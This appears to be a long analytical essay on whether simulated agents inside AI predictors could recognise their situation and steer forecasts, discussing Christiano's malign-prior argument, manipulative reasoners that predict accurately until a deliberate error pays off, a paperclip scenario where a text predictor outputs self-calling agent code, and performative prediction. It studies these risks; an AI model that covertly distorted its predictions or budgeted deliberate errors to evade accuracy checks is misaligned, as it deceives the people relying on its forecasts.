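A simulated agent often fails to notice flaws in the model that simulates it. An emulation that lacked the engineer's memories of last summer would get a clue from the gap only if it tried to recall that summer, noticed that it couldn't, and found this odd. The simulated stock trader that Douglas and colleagues described kept predicting profits without its private information. An imperfect emulation can still be convincing, and Chalmers similarly argues in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously* that the case for thinking we might be simulated needs only humanlike simulations, not perfect ones.

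Flaws in the surroundings are easier to notice. Nick Bostrom's *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003) argues that a simulation can leave out much of the world without its inhabitants noticing anything irregular. The simulators can omit the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior and include only the few properties of distant stars that people can observe. They can fill in what an electron microscope shows when someone looks through it, because the viewer usually can't check the image against the rest of the microscopic world.

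Bostrom makes an exception for devices, especially computers, that turn unobserved small-scale processes into results people can check. A simulation may have to represent these devices down to their individual logic elements, which makes it harder to emulate a software engineer with little compute. Suppose she asks her laptop for the prime factors of a thirty-digit number and multiplies them together to check. A real laptop would get the answer right within seconds, but a predictor that fills in plausible-looking digits will almost certainly get it wrong. The predictor has to do the factoring to avoid this discrepancy.

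The same emulation could therefore have many signs of simulation to detect in a crudely simulated office and none in a detailed one. The claim about detail considers only how detailed the agent model is, but the detail of the surroundings matters as much. Detection is most likely when a predictor emulates a person in fine detail and everything around her only roughly.

Predictors have a strong incentive to keep their simulations small. *Let's Hope We're Not Living in a Simulation* explains that philosophers who discuss small simulations distinguish *local* ones, which cover only a limited region, from *temporary* ones. A forecast about Friday's release would probably use a simulation that is both, covering one office for one afternoon. Nautilus' *Can We Prove the World Isn't a Simulation?* illustrates the problem with local simulations using the film *The Thirteenth Floor*, in which the simulators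 built only Southern California. When the protagonist tries to drive to Nevada, he passes road-closed signs, and then the mountains turn into thin green lines. A simulated person also phones people elsewhere, watches the news and travels, so a good local simulation has to expand on demand.

Harris, in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, attributes glitches that could reveal a simulation to faulty programming or limited computing power. Bostrom thought advanced simulators could prevent such a discovery by editing the memory of anyone who had noticed an anomaly, or by going back a few seconds and rerunning the simulation differently. To know when to do this, they would have to monitor what the simulated people believe.

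### Questions about implausible situations

Some cues that an agent is simulated don't depend on a flaw in the simulation. Suppose the managers worry about sabotage and ask what the engineer would do if a stranger offered her a million dollars to hold back the release. The predictor simulates her, her office and the stranger flawlessly. If a real engineer receives such an offer on one afternoon in a million, but one forecast in a thousand includes it, the offer is 1,000 times likelier in a simulation. If she started with odds of 1 to 1,000 that she was simulated, she would be at even odds after hearing the offer.

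This is compatible with the equal-likelihood argument, which covers an emulation that runs alongside the real person and gets the same inputs. Here the managers chose inputs that hardly ever occur. The emulation still does what the real engineer would do *if* a stranger made her that offer. She too would think of pranks, security drills and perhaps simulations. The managers would get an accurate answer to their question, including the suspicion.

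*Weeping Agents* raised this possibility in the exchange with Ruthenis, predicting that people would act as though simulated after hard breaks with expected reality that seemed too much like an experiment. The likelihood ratio depends on what users ask. Questions about a routine Friday give almost no cue that the agent is simulated. Questions about extreme temptations or sudden grants of power give a strong one, and someone testing an agent's trustworthiness would want to ask them.

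### What a goal description lacks, and what a belief variable adds

The engineer's original goal description can't make this inference, because it contains no evidence and no beliefs that evidence could change. The forecast based on it would stay at 77% even if the log were incomplete.

That changes once the description has a belief variable. Let b be the probability that she is simulated, starting at 0.1%, and give the model the two likelihoods for each cue, 50% and 1%. Suppose also that approving is worth 1.0 to her in a real office and 0 in a simulated one, where no software ships, while delaying is worth 0.4 in both because she gets a free evening. With β at 2, as before, the forecast changes as follows:

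| Cues so far | Probability that she is simulated (b) | Expected utility of approving | Forecast of approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 1.00 | 77% |
| The log | 5% | 0.95 | 75% |
| The log and the colleague | 71% | 0.29 | 44% |

The modelled engineer updates on evidence about whether she is simulated and acts on the result, even though these few lines of arithmetic contain no train of thought. The calculation works even at nesting depth 0. If the second step of the claim requires only validly inferring the conclusion from evidence, a coarse model can complete it.

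A defender of the claim could answer that someone has to put the variable and the likelihoods into a hand-built model. But human writing includes a great deal about simulations, so a network trained on it may represent the idea whether or not it reproduces anyone's thinking in detail.

The defender has a better point, which is that emulations and goal descriptions get their evidence differently. An emulation observes its simulated office, which exposes it to every shortcut the predictor took there. With a goal description, the predictor estimates what the real engineer has seen and sets the belief variable b to match, so a shortcut elsewhere in the model needn't affect her beliefs. It affects them only if the predictor wrongly assumes she saw it, for example because it mistakes its own missing data about the log for a gap in the real log. A goal description with a belief variable can therefore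 conclude that it is simulated, but a glitch is less likely to cause that conclusion than it would be in an emulation.

### Is detection just a modelling error?

If the modelled engineer sees two glitches that the real engineer doesn't, the forecast falls to 44% when it should be 77%. In the comments on *Research Agenda*, Ruthenis treats a simulated agent that recognises the simulation and breaks out of it as the same kind of error, since the model gets part of the world wrong. Ruthenis argues that a process powerful enough to build an accurate world model must be able to find and fix the model's errors, and that the methods that handle lesser bugs should handle this one too.

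The argument works well for glitches that distort forecasts about ordinary events. The managers learn on Friday what the engineer did, and training a predictor on such outcomes tends to correct whatever caused its errors. But nobody can observe how she would have answered a stranger who never came, so any correction to forecasts about hypothetical questions has to carry over from cases that people can check. Ruthenis expects that it will, but offers this as an intuition.

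Training also rewards a predictor for accurate forecasts rather than for an accurate simulation of the office. The predictor could improve its forecasts by filling in the missing log entries or by making the modelled engineer indifferent to them. The second change would leave the log incomplete, which could matter when the predictor models an agent that does care about logs.

The commenter replied that a simulated agent's escape is a failure of safety but not necessarily of modelling. The commenter argued that plenty of real people already act on the assumption that they are simulated, or have rules for cooperating with whoever might be running the simulation, and that a correct model of them has to reproduce that conduct. Elga, for example, argues that Dr. Evil should surrender because he might be the duplicate. If Elga is right and Dr. Evil acts accordingly, the real Dr. Evil surrenders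 on the real moon. A model in which he fought on would be wrong, so fixing errors in the model can't remove the surrender.

This reply refutes the idea that accuracy alone keeps modelled agents from acting as if they are simulated, but it doesn't show that any of them can tell that they are. The people in question believe they are simulated even though, by assumption, they are real, and their models inherit that belief. The commenter also gave no examples or numbers to support "plenty". Chalmers puts the probability that we are simulated at about 25%, which Godfrey-Smith considers large enough to affect practical decisions, but someone can hold such a belief without acting on it.

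The commenter also argued that a simulation must differ from reality in at least one important way. The real office contains the predictor's forecasts, but a simulated office could contain them only if it held another predictor with its own simulated office, and so on without end. If that were right, the engineer could look for where the regress stops. Ruthenis answered that a good model would skip to the result of the endless nesting.

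In a simple case, the predictor can easily make the simulated and real screens match. In the launch-date example, a forecast above 70% raised the engineer's probability of approving from 77% to 83%. The predictor can put "83%" on the simulated screen, find that she approves 83% of the time, and report 83%. Both screens then show the same number without an inner predictor, and the simulated engineer has no cue to find. In harder cases, a predictor may fail to find a consistent number.

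The reply is stronger when the real agent is an AI system. Most engineers never meet a copy of themselves, but developers routinely test AI agents in invented situations, and researchers have begun to measure how often the agents recognise this. An AI agent that knows about the practice has good reason to start from odds far above 1 to 1,000, and an accurate model of that agent would start from the same odds.

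## How a simulated reasoner could steer a prediction

Suppose the modelled engineer has concluded that she is probably inside the forecasting system. Everything she does affects the forecast anyway, but for strategic influence she has to choose an action because of that effect. She might approve a release that she would normally delay, for example, so that a high forecast leads the managers to announce a launch date. For this to work, four conditions have to hold:

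1. The forecast depends on her action. If the predictor runs her once and reports the result, her decision is the forecast. If it runs her a hundred times, one decision moves the forecast by a single percentage point, although a hundred copies with the same idea could move it a long way.
2. The agent model represents this dependence. She has to know which action leads to which forecast, and what the managers will do about it.
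3. She cares about the result. The launch will happen outside the simulation, so an engineer who wants only a free evening has no reason to bother.
4. Her behaviour survives the selection for accuracy. If the modelled engineer approves when the real one delays, the forecast is wrong, and training tends to remove whatever made it wrong.

Surviving selection is the hardest requirement to meet. The modelled agent meets it if the real engineer does the same thing, because the forecast is then correct. Otherwise, the agent has to act as the real engineer would almost all the time and deviate only when a wrong forecast would achieve enough to justify the lost accuracy. An emulated software engineer is unlikely to manage that, but in 2016 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that whole civilizations might, under one idealized method of prediction.

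### Weighing programs by their length

The method uses the *universal prior*, also called the Solomonoff prior, which assigns a probability to every possible string of bits before any data arrive. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), a detailed exposition of Christiano's argument, starts from all the computer programs that print a string when they run without input. Each program p gets a weight that halves with every additional bit of its length ℓ(p). The probability of a string x is the total weight of the programs that print it:

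$$P(x)=\sum_{p\ \text{prints}\ x}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Predicting the next bit after 0101 means comparing the probabilities of 01010 and 01011, scaled to add up to one. Each program is a hypothesis about where the data come from. Programs that disagree with the data so far are ruled out, and the shorter ones among the rest get more weight. The data could be the company's whole record of emails, build logs and approvals. No computer can do this calculation exactly, because it covers infinitely many programs and no general method identifies the ones that never finish. Theorists use it as an ideal to compare practical methods against.

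Running time doesn't appear in the formula, so hypotheses that need a huge amount of computation can still do well. A program that repeats a step 10<sup>100</sup> times can count as simpler than one that repeats it 48,271,906 times, because the larger number is shorter to write down. Xu considers several programs that would all predict what a certain person types next. One could simulate the person's surroundings, another the whole Earth, another the whole universe from its beginning, and another a different universe whose inhabitants simulate ours. Simulating the universe may take a shorter program than simulating the Earth, because the universe probably began in a simpler state than the Earth is in now. Much of the universe program's length would go into a *pointer*, the instructions for finding the person's keyboard in all of space and time.

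The shortest way to get a result can be indirect. Xu illustrates this with an invented version of the programming language Python in which programmers have to type every letter of code ten times, except inside quotation marks. Python has a command that runs quoted text as code, so the shortest way to write almost any program in the invented language is to type that command with each letter repeated ten times and put an ordinary Python program in the quotation marks. Similarly, the shortest program that predicts events in our universe could be one that runs a different universe, absurd as that looks, if the other universe is simple enough and its inhabitants work out the predictions.

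### The argument step by step

Many very short programs simulate whole worlds. The standard example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few fixed rules and can form very complex patterns. Xu estimates that, in a favourable programming language, the rules take 6 bytes, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life takes 8, and specifying which cell to read as output takes 2. The 8-byte figure is little more than a guess, and Xu's range for the whole program is 10 to 1,000 bytes. For comparison, Xu thinks someone using the prior for an important decision would have data containing at least a million bytes of information.

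Christiano argues that, given enough time, living things in such a world will spread through it and work out its physics. They will notice that a very short program could generate their world, and that anyone who predicts with the universal prior therefore gives that program some weight. They infer their situation from the simplicity of their physics, whereas the modelled engineer had to infer hers from glitches or odd questions. If they also care about what happens in other universes, they have a reason to influence the predictions.

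To do that, they need an *output channel*, a part of their world from which the program reads the bits it prints. In Xu's example, a program simulates our universe and, from the year 2100, prints a 1 every hour if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and a 0 if there isn't. People could control its output by moving iron, but this would achieve almost nothing because the program is long and has very little weight. The inhabitants of a simple world, however, could look for the channels that take the fewest bits to describe and write to many of them at once.

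The inhabitants use the channels to send predictions. They work out where people in other universes use the universal prior for important decisions, and they predict the data those people will see. It doesn't matter if they are wrong about everything else. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a version of the prior that favours the inhabitants' world, and that one decision in a thousand is important. By concentrating on those cases, the inhabitants multiply their weight there by a billion to a trillion, which has the same effect as making their program 30 to 40 bits shorter. The honest program, which simulates our universe and points to the right spot in it, gets no such advantage, because its pointer has to single out one camera or one office from everything that exists.

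Once the inhabitants have a large share of the weight because of their accurate predictions, they distort a prediction that matters to them. The managers asked about an engineer, but their answer would come from beings they had never heard of, in another world. Participants in this debate call a prior *malign* if beings like these control a substantial part of its predictions.

### What a deliberate error costs

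Selection for accuracy still applies to the inhabitants, because every error reduces their program's weight. A small example shows how many errors they can make before their program has too little weight to influence the prediction. It uses an equivalent version of the prior in which each program gives a probability for the next observation instead of printing it.

Suppose the manipulative program is 10 bits shorter than the honest one. It then starts with 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, times the weight. On ordinary Fridays the two programs give the same forecasts, so their relative weights don't change. One Friday, the inhabitants want the managers to believe that the release will slip. The honest program gives approval a probability of 90%, and the manipulative one gives it 1%. The combined forecast, weighted 1,024 to 1, is about 1%, so the managers cancel the launch event.

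The engineer approves the release after all. The honest program gave this outcome 90 times as much probability, so the manipulative program's lead shrinks by a factor of 90, to about 11 to 1. That lead allows one more, weaker attempt. Another error of the same size puts the manipulative program behind by 8 to 1, and after that it can do little harm.

| Deliberate error | Odds beforehand, manipulative to honest | Combined forecast of approval |
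|---|---|---|
| First | 1,024 to 1 | 1% |
| Second | 11 to 1 | 8% |
| Third | 1 to 8 | 80% |

The inhabitants can keep up smaller distortions for much longer. The managers announce a launch date only if the forecast is above 70%. If the honest forecast is 77% and the inhabitants want no announcement, they need only say 69%. If 77% is the true probability, this reduces their lead by about 0.02 bits per Friday on average, compared with 6.5 bits for the blatant error. The combined forecast stays below 70% as long as the lead is more than 7 to 1, so inhabitants who start with a lead of 10 bits can do this for about three hundred Fridays. Whenever a decision depends on a threshold and the honest forecast is near it, the inhabitants can change the decision while losing very little of their lead.

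In this example, the combined forecasts can do at most about 10 bits worse in total than the honest program's, however the errors are spread out. But this limit doesn't restrict when the errors occur, which matters because one decision may be more important than a thousand others.

The example assumes the 10-bit lead. The argument depends on the real difference in length between the best honest program and the best manipulative one, which nobody has calculated. If the honest program were 10 bits shorter instead, the inhabitants' 1% forecast would lower the combined forecast only from 90% to 89.9%.

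### Whether the inhabitants could do it

Xu argues that a program can predict correctly and later start to deceive without containing an instruction to deceive. The program contains simple physics, and its inhabitants decide by reasoning to predict accurately until the right moment. Their plan follows from the program, so it adds nothing to its length. An honest program is therefore not necessarily shorter, even though a manipulative one may seem to need everything the honest program needs plus an instruction to deceive.

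It is less clear that they could find the output channel. *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, a critique of Christiano's argument, points out that the rules that run a simulated world are separate from the rules that write the output. The inhabitants feel the effects of the world's rules but can't observe anything about the output rules. If their program has 80 output instructions, each of which may write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing, there are 3<sup>80</sup> possibilities, or about 10<sup>38</sup>. No experiment inside the world could rule out any of them, so even very intelligent inhabitants could only guess.

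Christiano replied in the comments that the inhabitants don't need to identify the right output rule. Most rules produce garbage or read places that nobody could control, so the inhabitants can ignore them. They can target many of the remaining rules at once, for example by arranging star-sized clumps of matter into a pattern or by producing collisions of unprecedented energy. They get no feedback on whether this works. But the honest program also needs a very particular output rule that reads a certain camera on an early Earth, and nobody built that camera to be easy to find from outside the universe. The fair comparison is between two unlikely output rules, and Christiano thinks the inhabitants' rule is much more likely.

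This reply is right that only relative length counts, but it doesn't show that the inhabitants would choose to make the attempt. The critic considers that choice irrational, because they would be using resources on a guess about a channel they can never check. Christiano answers that the attempt can take few resources. If a civilization holds a lottery that gives it only a 1% chance of trying, it loses 7 bits of weight. That is a small loss if the lead is hundreds of bits, but in the example above it would cut the lead from 1,024 to 1 to about 10 to 1 before the inhabitants had told any lies. The critic also objects that each such step replaces sensible goal-directed behaviour with chance, until the inhabitants' goals explain very little of what they do.

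Even civilizations able to manipulate a forecast might cancel each other out, since many with opposite aims could be trying to influence it. Xu thinks the cancellation would be incomplete. A world's weight falls so steeply with the length of its description that a single simple world may dominate any given decision. If a hundred worlds were equally matched, each could act with a probability of 1% and otherwise let the others act.

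### Steering a search from the inside

The inhabitants also have to know what the users of the prior will do. The blogger nostalgebraist questioned whether they can in a 2024 post, which the online forum LessWrong lists in *Malign Prior Arguments*, its index of the debate. The universal prior is uncomputable, so no one inside a computable world can simulate a person who uses it. At best, the inhabitants can simulate people who use a computable approximation, and nostalgebraist sees several problems with that.

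For one thing, a world's simulation of itself lags behind the world. The inhabitants simulate a universe containing a predictor, which runs the program that contains the inhabitants. The inner copy of their world must advance more slowly than the original, because the original has to compute all its other galaxies as well as the simulation. By the time the inhabitants see the predictor read a certain spot in their world, the moment it reads is in their distant past and they can no longer change it. They might guess that the predictor will use the same spot again, but to decide what to write there, they would have to forecast events in the predictor's universe far beyond the point their simulation had reached.

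The inhabitants would also expect people to use a method that works in practice, and practical methods give less weight to slow programs. The program for the inhabitants' own world is extremely slow, because it has to simulate a universe from its beginning to predict even one email. A practical method would give that program hardly any weight, so the inhabitants can't influence the predictions people actually make, even though they can influence the universal prior, which nobody can use.

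Both problems reflect a more general doubt about whether something inside a search could understand the whole search well enough to steer it. A predictor that weighs programs is searching through them, and the inhabitants are part of what it searches. If they understood the search that well, the predictor could discard all the other programs and ask them instead.

A commenter answered that steering takes less knowledge than searching. Suppose a government recruits ten experts to advise it. One of them can guess which signals the officials use to decide whom to trust, notice where the other nine are weak, and exploit both without setting up a second government with ten cloned advisers. Another participant objected that the other nine can do the same, so each expert has to outguess nine equals. The first commenter replied that some people are still better at this than others, and they win.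 The example refutes the general claim that anyone able to steer a search could replace it. It is weaker evidence that Christiano's inhabitants could steer one, because an expert has dealt with officials before and sees how they react, while the inhabitants have to infer everything about their audience from first principles and get no feedback.

The commenter also defended idealization, arguing that theorists often study an ideal case and then adjust for the differences that matter in practice. nostalgebraist replied that some idealizations give wrong results however close reality comes to them. For example, engineers who treat air as having no viscosity miss the thin layer of slowed air along an aeroplane's wing, which strongly affects how the wing behaves. In the ideal version of Christiano's argument, the prior inside the inhabitants' simulation is the same object as the prior outside,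 so one analysis covers both. With approximations, each simulated predictor contains a cruder one, and the result depends on the whole series.

The commenter countered that crude inner layers often do little harm. Some chess programs treat distant moves as random and still play well. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's nested models similarly treat other agents as noise at the lowest level. Neither participant had a formal model of the disputed case, so it remains unclear whether the argument about an ideal predictor applies to any predictor that people could build.

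Others accept more of the argument but doubt its practical importance. In the title of a 2022 post listed in the LessWrong index, Charlie Steiner accepts that the prior is malign but adds "It's not a big deal." Cole Wyeth moved part of the way towards the argument in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025). Wyeth had previously thought that using the universal prior was simply correct reasoning. If the prior gave a high probability to being in a simulation that someone was about to tamper with, its users should take that possibility seriously too, and it would be wrong to call this an attack.

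Wyeth changed position because the universal prior doesn't include a fact we know, which is that anything making predictions about our universe is a physical part of it, such as a computer or a brain. The prior allows for data from anywhere, even the middle of a star. The honest program therefore needs extra bits to specify that the data come from a robot's sensors on an inhabited planet. A program containing aliens who target decision-makers needs far fewer of these bits, because such aliens would already ignore places like the middle of a star. As a result, the prior gives the aliens more weight than a reasoner who knew it was part of the world would.

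Wyeth still lists many obstacles. The aliens' world has to be simple and produce intelligent life fairly early, because a pointer to a very late time may take too many bits. The aliens also need enormous computing resources and a strong interest in other universes. The hypothesis that they are about to interfere loses credibility with every important moment that passes without interference. Wyeth guesses that the universal prior probably isn't malign "in practice".

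### What a limited computing budget removes

The inhabitants of these worlds are modelled in as much detail as an agent can be, since their thoughts emerge from physics simulated one step at a time. This is because the universal prior doesn't penalise a hypothesis for the number of steps it takes to run. A few simple rules that eventually produce a mind may take far fewer bits than a description of the mind itself, so the prior favours simulating the physics even if that takes 10<sup>100</sup> steps. Steering a forecast doesn't require this much detail. The inhabitants need to know how their actions affect the forecast and to care about the result, and the argument gives no reason to think that a being must consist of simulated atoms to do so.

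Schmidhuber (2002) criticized the universal prior for giving high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute, and proposed a measure based on the fastest way of computing the data. A simple penalty of this kind adds one bit to a program's effective length each time its running time doubles. The penalty would be 332 bits for a world that takes 10<sup>100</sup> steps and 40 bits for a direct predictor that takes 10<sup>12</sup>. The 292-bit difference would outweigh both the 10-bit lead in the example and the 30 to 40 bits that Xu thinks the inhabitants could gain by concentrating on important decisions. But 292 bits is only about 37 bytes, so the penalty may not decide which program gets more weight if their lengths differ by thousands of bytes.

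A fixed limit on running time is more decisive, because no real computer can take 10<sup>100</sup> steps. It excludes every world that has to evolve its inhabitants from basic physics, along with any manipulators in it. As one commenter on Wyeth's post pointed out, it also excludes the honest program they were competing with, which simulates our own universe. The remaining hypotheses are shortcuts that predict the engineer's emails without computing the motion of every particle in her office.

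The remaining shortcuts could still be harmful. The same commenter argued that a search through a huge number of fast programs would plausibly find an efficient general reasoner. If that reasoner had a goal, it could predict accurately until a wrong prediction would serve that goal, and then make one. A time limit would favour it over a simulated civilization because it would be much less detailed.

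Such a search comes with a mathematical guarantee about its errors, which another commenter thought would keep it well behaved. If the search covers all programs up to some length and running time, its total error exceeds that of any program in the range by no more than that program's length in bits. This is weak protection against a patient manipulator. If the best honest program were 1,000 bits long, the guarantee would allow about 150 errors as bad as the 1% forecast. It also covers only predictions that someone later checks. A reasoner could give false answers about what the engineer would do if a stranger offered her money, and it would lose no weight as long as no stranger came. The sceptical commenter offered to pay perhaps $400 for a convincing explanation of how error guarantees could rule out reasoners with goals of their own.

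A separate dispute is whether speed penalties would also stop a coarse reasoner from cooperating with distant aliens. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* argued that a speed penalty wouldn't solve the problem, and a commenter asked whether an abstract reasoner wouldn't still have to simulate the aliens to learn what they wanted. If so, the penalty would stop this route too, but if the reasoner could work out their wishes without simulating them, the time saved would remove the penalty's main effect. David Matolcsi, in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024), goes further, arguing that Christiano's conclusion doesn't depend on the universal prior because a more general argument also leads to it.

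Making the agent models coarser doesn't remove a reasoner of this kind. In Christiano's argument, the manipulator is part of the hypothesis that produces the forecast about the engineer, rather than a model of her. Even if the designer requires the predictor to represent her with three numbers and a belief variable, the manipulator could adjust those three numbers as easily as it could distort a full emulation.

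## How a goal description can cause harm without any self-awareness

The engineer's goal description contains no beliefs, so it doesn't specify what her options would lead to. Those outcomes have to be predicted before the formula can assign a utility to each option, and the predictor's own world model already describes causes and effects in detail. The easiest implementation searches that world model for actions that would get the engineer what she wants. But the model may include things she has never heard of, such as the predictor itself and the people who read its forecasts.

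### When the predictor's beliefs stand in for the agent's

Suppose the managers have kept their forecasting system secret. It reads the team's status notes, and when its forecast is rosy, the managers give the team two extra testers. So instead of approving or delaying on Friday, the engineer could put off the decision and fill the status notes with good news, which would raise the next forecast and bring in the testers. A search through the predictor's world model finds this option and rates it at 1.5, because she would end up with a better release. Approving is still rated at 1.0 and delaying at 0.4, and β is 2. The three exponentials are about 20.1, 7.39 and 2.23, so the formula gives a 68% chance that she will act to move the forecast.

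The real engineer knows of no forecast. From where she sits, padding the notes means misleading her colleagues for no benefit, which is worth perhaps −1.0 to her. A belief variable can represent the difference. Let b be the probability, in her view, that the managers follow a forecast based on the notes. Padding the notes then has an expected utility of b × 1.5 + (1 − b) × (−1.0), and the result depends on whose value of b the predictor uses:

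| Value of b | Expected utility of padding the notes | Forecast that she pads the notes | Forecast that she approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (the engineer's own) | −1.0 | 1% | 76% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 15% | 66% |
| 100% (the predictor's) | 1.5 | 68% | 25% |

The effect disappears once the model uses the engineer's own beliefs. The remaining 1% is the randomness that the formula gives every option on the list. The fix added one number and no account of how she thinks, so the model is about as coarse as before. A cognitive emulation would have avoided the mistake, because an emulated engineer uses only what the real engineer remembers. More detail makes the predictor safer here, which is the opposite of what we would expect from the claim about detail.

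The shortcut usually works because the engineer's beliefs match the predictor's world model on nearly everything in the office. It also saves the memory and computation needed to keep a separate set of beliefs for every modelled person. It fails only where the predictor's world model contains relevant information that the person lacks, such as the fact that the predictor exists. *Agents are dangerous*, an essay from agent foundations, makes the general point that only its world model limits what a general-purpose search can optimize. A search that uses the predictor's world model can therefore use any information in it.

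So far this is only a prediction error. It could still hurt someone, since managers who read that an engineer is 68% likely to deceive them may well take her off the project. But the harm wouldn't serve any goal, including the one the model ascribes to her, and training would tend to correct the error after enough Fridays without padded notes. As with glitches in a simulation, training is less certain to correct errors about hypothetical questions, because nobody can check the answers.

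### A dangerous plan in an accurate answer

Using the engineer's own beliefs doesn't help if the managers want a plan that uses the predictor's knowledge. Suppose they ask how a brilliant engineer with full information would get the release out by Friday, whatever it takes. The best plan might be to switch off the failing tests and forge a colleague's sign-off. The prediction would be correct, and the managers would have a harmful plan that they might carry out.

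*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Veedrac, builds a scenario on this possibility. The system is a text predictor with no wants, no memory from one run to the next, and no ability to think ahead for longer than the equivalent of about ten seconds. Its user asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and it suggests two online shops. When the user asks for a better way, it prints a short program that would prompt the same text predictor for a list of ideas, prompt it again for code to implement each idea, and run all the code.

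That program is a crude agent, with a goal and a routine for pursuing it. The text predictor printed it because it was imitating a helpful expert, who would have known that such a tool existed and might work. Self-awareness played no part, since only a line in the prompt identified the system as a language model, and the system had to guess the name of the command that would call it.

Veedrac imagines two endings. In one, the user runs the program, and some of its many copies add error handling, shared records and ways to coordinate, until together they form a powerful paperclip optimizer. In the other, which Veedrac calls the true ending, the user reads the code, decides not to run it and orders from a shop. Veedrac concludes from both that the danger lies in optimization, because a system that is very good at general tasks puts dangerous things within reach. Agents matter because they are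 the most accessible of these things. Forbidding the predictor to call itself wouldn't make it safe, since it could recommend calling another model.

This story is not evidence that a real system would behave this way, and its first ending assumes that a loose collection of generated scripts could organise itself. It does show that a system without goals could produce a dangerous answer. In the comments on *Optimality is the tiger and agents are its teeth*, one reader called the claim that "agency is orthogonal to optimization power" clearly false on any reasonable definitions of the two. *Agents are dangerous* likewise treats agents as more dangerous than optimization alone, partly because an agent can give itself more optimization power. Both objections are compatible with the scenario, because a plan can be harmful even if an agent pursuing it on its own would be worse.

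The predictor only reports the plan, so the user can still refuse to carry it out. In the true ending, the user declines and nothing happens. Veedrac concedes that declining would be much harder if an intelligent agent were trying to get the code run. Such an agent could respond to a refusal by rewording its proposal or hiding the alarming part. A predictor that merely answers the question does neither, and gives the same answer however the user is likely to react. This protects only people who read the answers and understand them. A company that feeds each answer straight into a computer's command line has removed the step at which someone could refuse.

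The search might also be too weak or too narrow to find the plan. A low β can make it too weak. Suppose the predictor considers 1,000 ordinary plans worth 0.4 each and one destructive plan worth 1.5. With β at 2, the ordinary plans have a combined weight of about 2,226 and the destructive plan has a weight of about 20, so the predictor gives the destructive plan a probability of under 1%. With β at 10, the weights are about 55,000 and 3.3 million, and the destructive plan gets 98%. The search is too narrow if, for example, its list of options contains only steps that company policy allows, because then the forged sign-off never appears, whatever β is.

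Both limits make the predictor less useful. A low β works well for an engineer who picks among plans half at random, but it would poorly predict the highly capable AI agents that a guardrail has to judge. A guardrail with a short list of permitted options would also predict poorly, because its purpose is to anticipate actions outside that list.

### A forecast selected for its effects

In the examples so far, the predictor's output wasn't selected for its effect on the managers. A goal description could also go wrong by causing the output to be selected for that effect. Suppose the engineer would like to have a public launch date, whatever she decides about the release, and values having one at 0.5. The managers announce a date only if the forecast of approval is above 80%. Her liking for a date gives the real engineer no reason to approve, since she doesn't know about the forecast and can't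 affect the announcement. The right forecast is still 77%, so the managers announce nothing.

If the search now uses the predictor's world model, which correctly represents the forecast as depending on the modelled engineer's decision, it treats the announcement as a consequence of approving. It rates approving at 1.0 + 0.5 = 1.5 and leaves delaying at 0.4, which makes the forecast 90%. The managers read this forecast and announce a date.

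This meets the definition of strategic influence, because the modelled action gained weight through its effect on the predictor's output. The model consists of a few numbers and contains no inference that it is inside a predictor, so this is a counterexample to the claim that only a cognitive emulation could exert such influence. The example is constructed, though, and it is an open question whether any trained network searches this way.

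Requiring accurate forecasts discourages this kind of influence, because the real engineer approves only 77% of the time. But it doesn't help if the forecast makes itself true. Suppose she doesn't particularly like launch dates, but would be so embarrassed to delay after an announcement that approving becomes worth 1.5 to her. Then forecasts of 77% and 90% would both be correct. If the forecast is 77%, the managers announce nothing and she approves 77% of the time. If it is 90%, they announce a date and she approves 90% of the time.

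Researchers call this *performative prediction*. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) applies the term to any case where making a prediction can change reality. The change can also make the prediction false. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a disease forecast that alarms a government into taking drastic measures, which then make the forecast look mistaken.

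Social scientists once argued over whether a correct public forecast was possible at all. As Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, recounts, Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, settled the basic question in 1954. Write f(p) for the probability of an event after someone announces the forecast p. A forecast is self-consistent if

$$f(p)=p$$

and a standard theorem guarantees at least one such *fixed point* whenever f is continuous. The difficulty is now that there may be several. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers who see a high number withdraw their money. With the reaction that Oesterheld and colleagues assume, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% all come true.

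Heitzig worries about how a predictor chooses among several correct answers. Any rule for choosing one determines something about the world that the question left open, and a capable system could in principle adjust the rule to produce outcomes it favours. He does not object to the influence itself, since people consult a predictor in order to be influenced by its answer.

#### Whether training rewards the choice

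*Predictors as Agents*, an online essay, argued that ordinary training for accuracy would make a predictor prefer futures that are easier to predict. In its example, Bob suspects his colleague Alice of plotting against him and asks a predictor what she will do. If it predicts that she will denounce him, he spreads rumours about her and she denounces him. If it predicts that she will support him, he makes peace and she supports him. Either forecast would come true, so according to the essay, the predictor would output whichever future was easier to predict. With a very powerful predictor and many possible self-fulfilling predictions, this could lead to extreme results, such as a speech that makes its listeners behave in a completely predictable way.

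The author later withdrew the argument. Suppose the predictor forecasts the denunciation 70% of the time and the reconciliation 30%. Each forecast makes itself true, so the outcomes it learns from occur in the same proportions. Training pushes the predictor to match those proportions, which it already does. It may get better at predicting the details of a denunciation, but nothing pushes it towards reconciliations, even if they are easier to predict. The author still expected the predictor's learning biases to shift the mixture towards simpler fixed points, which could look strange but wouldn't be optimization.

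The withdrawal is correct for training that copies past outcomes, and the original argument is correct for some other kinds of training. *Performative Prediction* (2020), which introduced the term, draws the relevant distinction. A forecast is *performatively stable* if it is the best forecast for the outcomes it causes. It is *performatively optimal* if no other forecast would score better when each is scored on the outcomes it causes.

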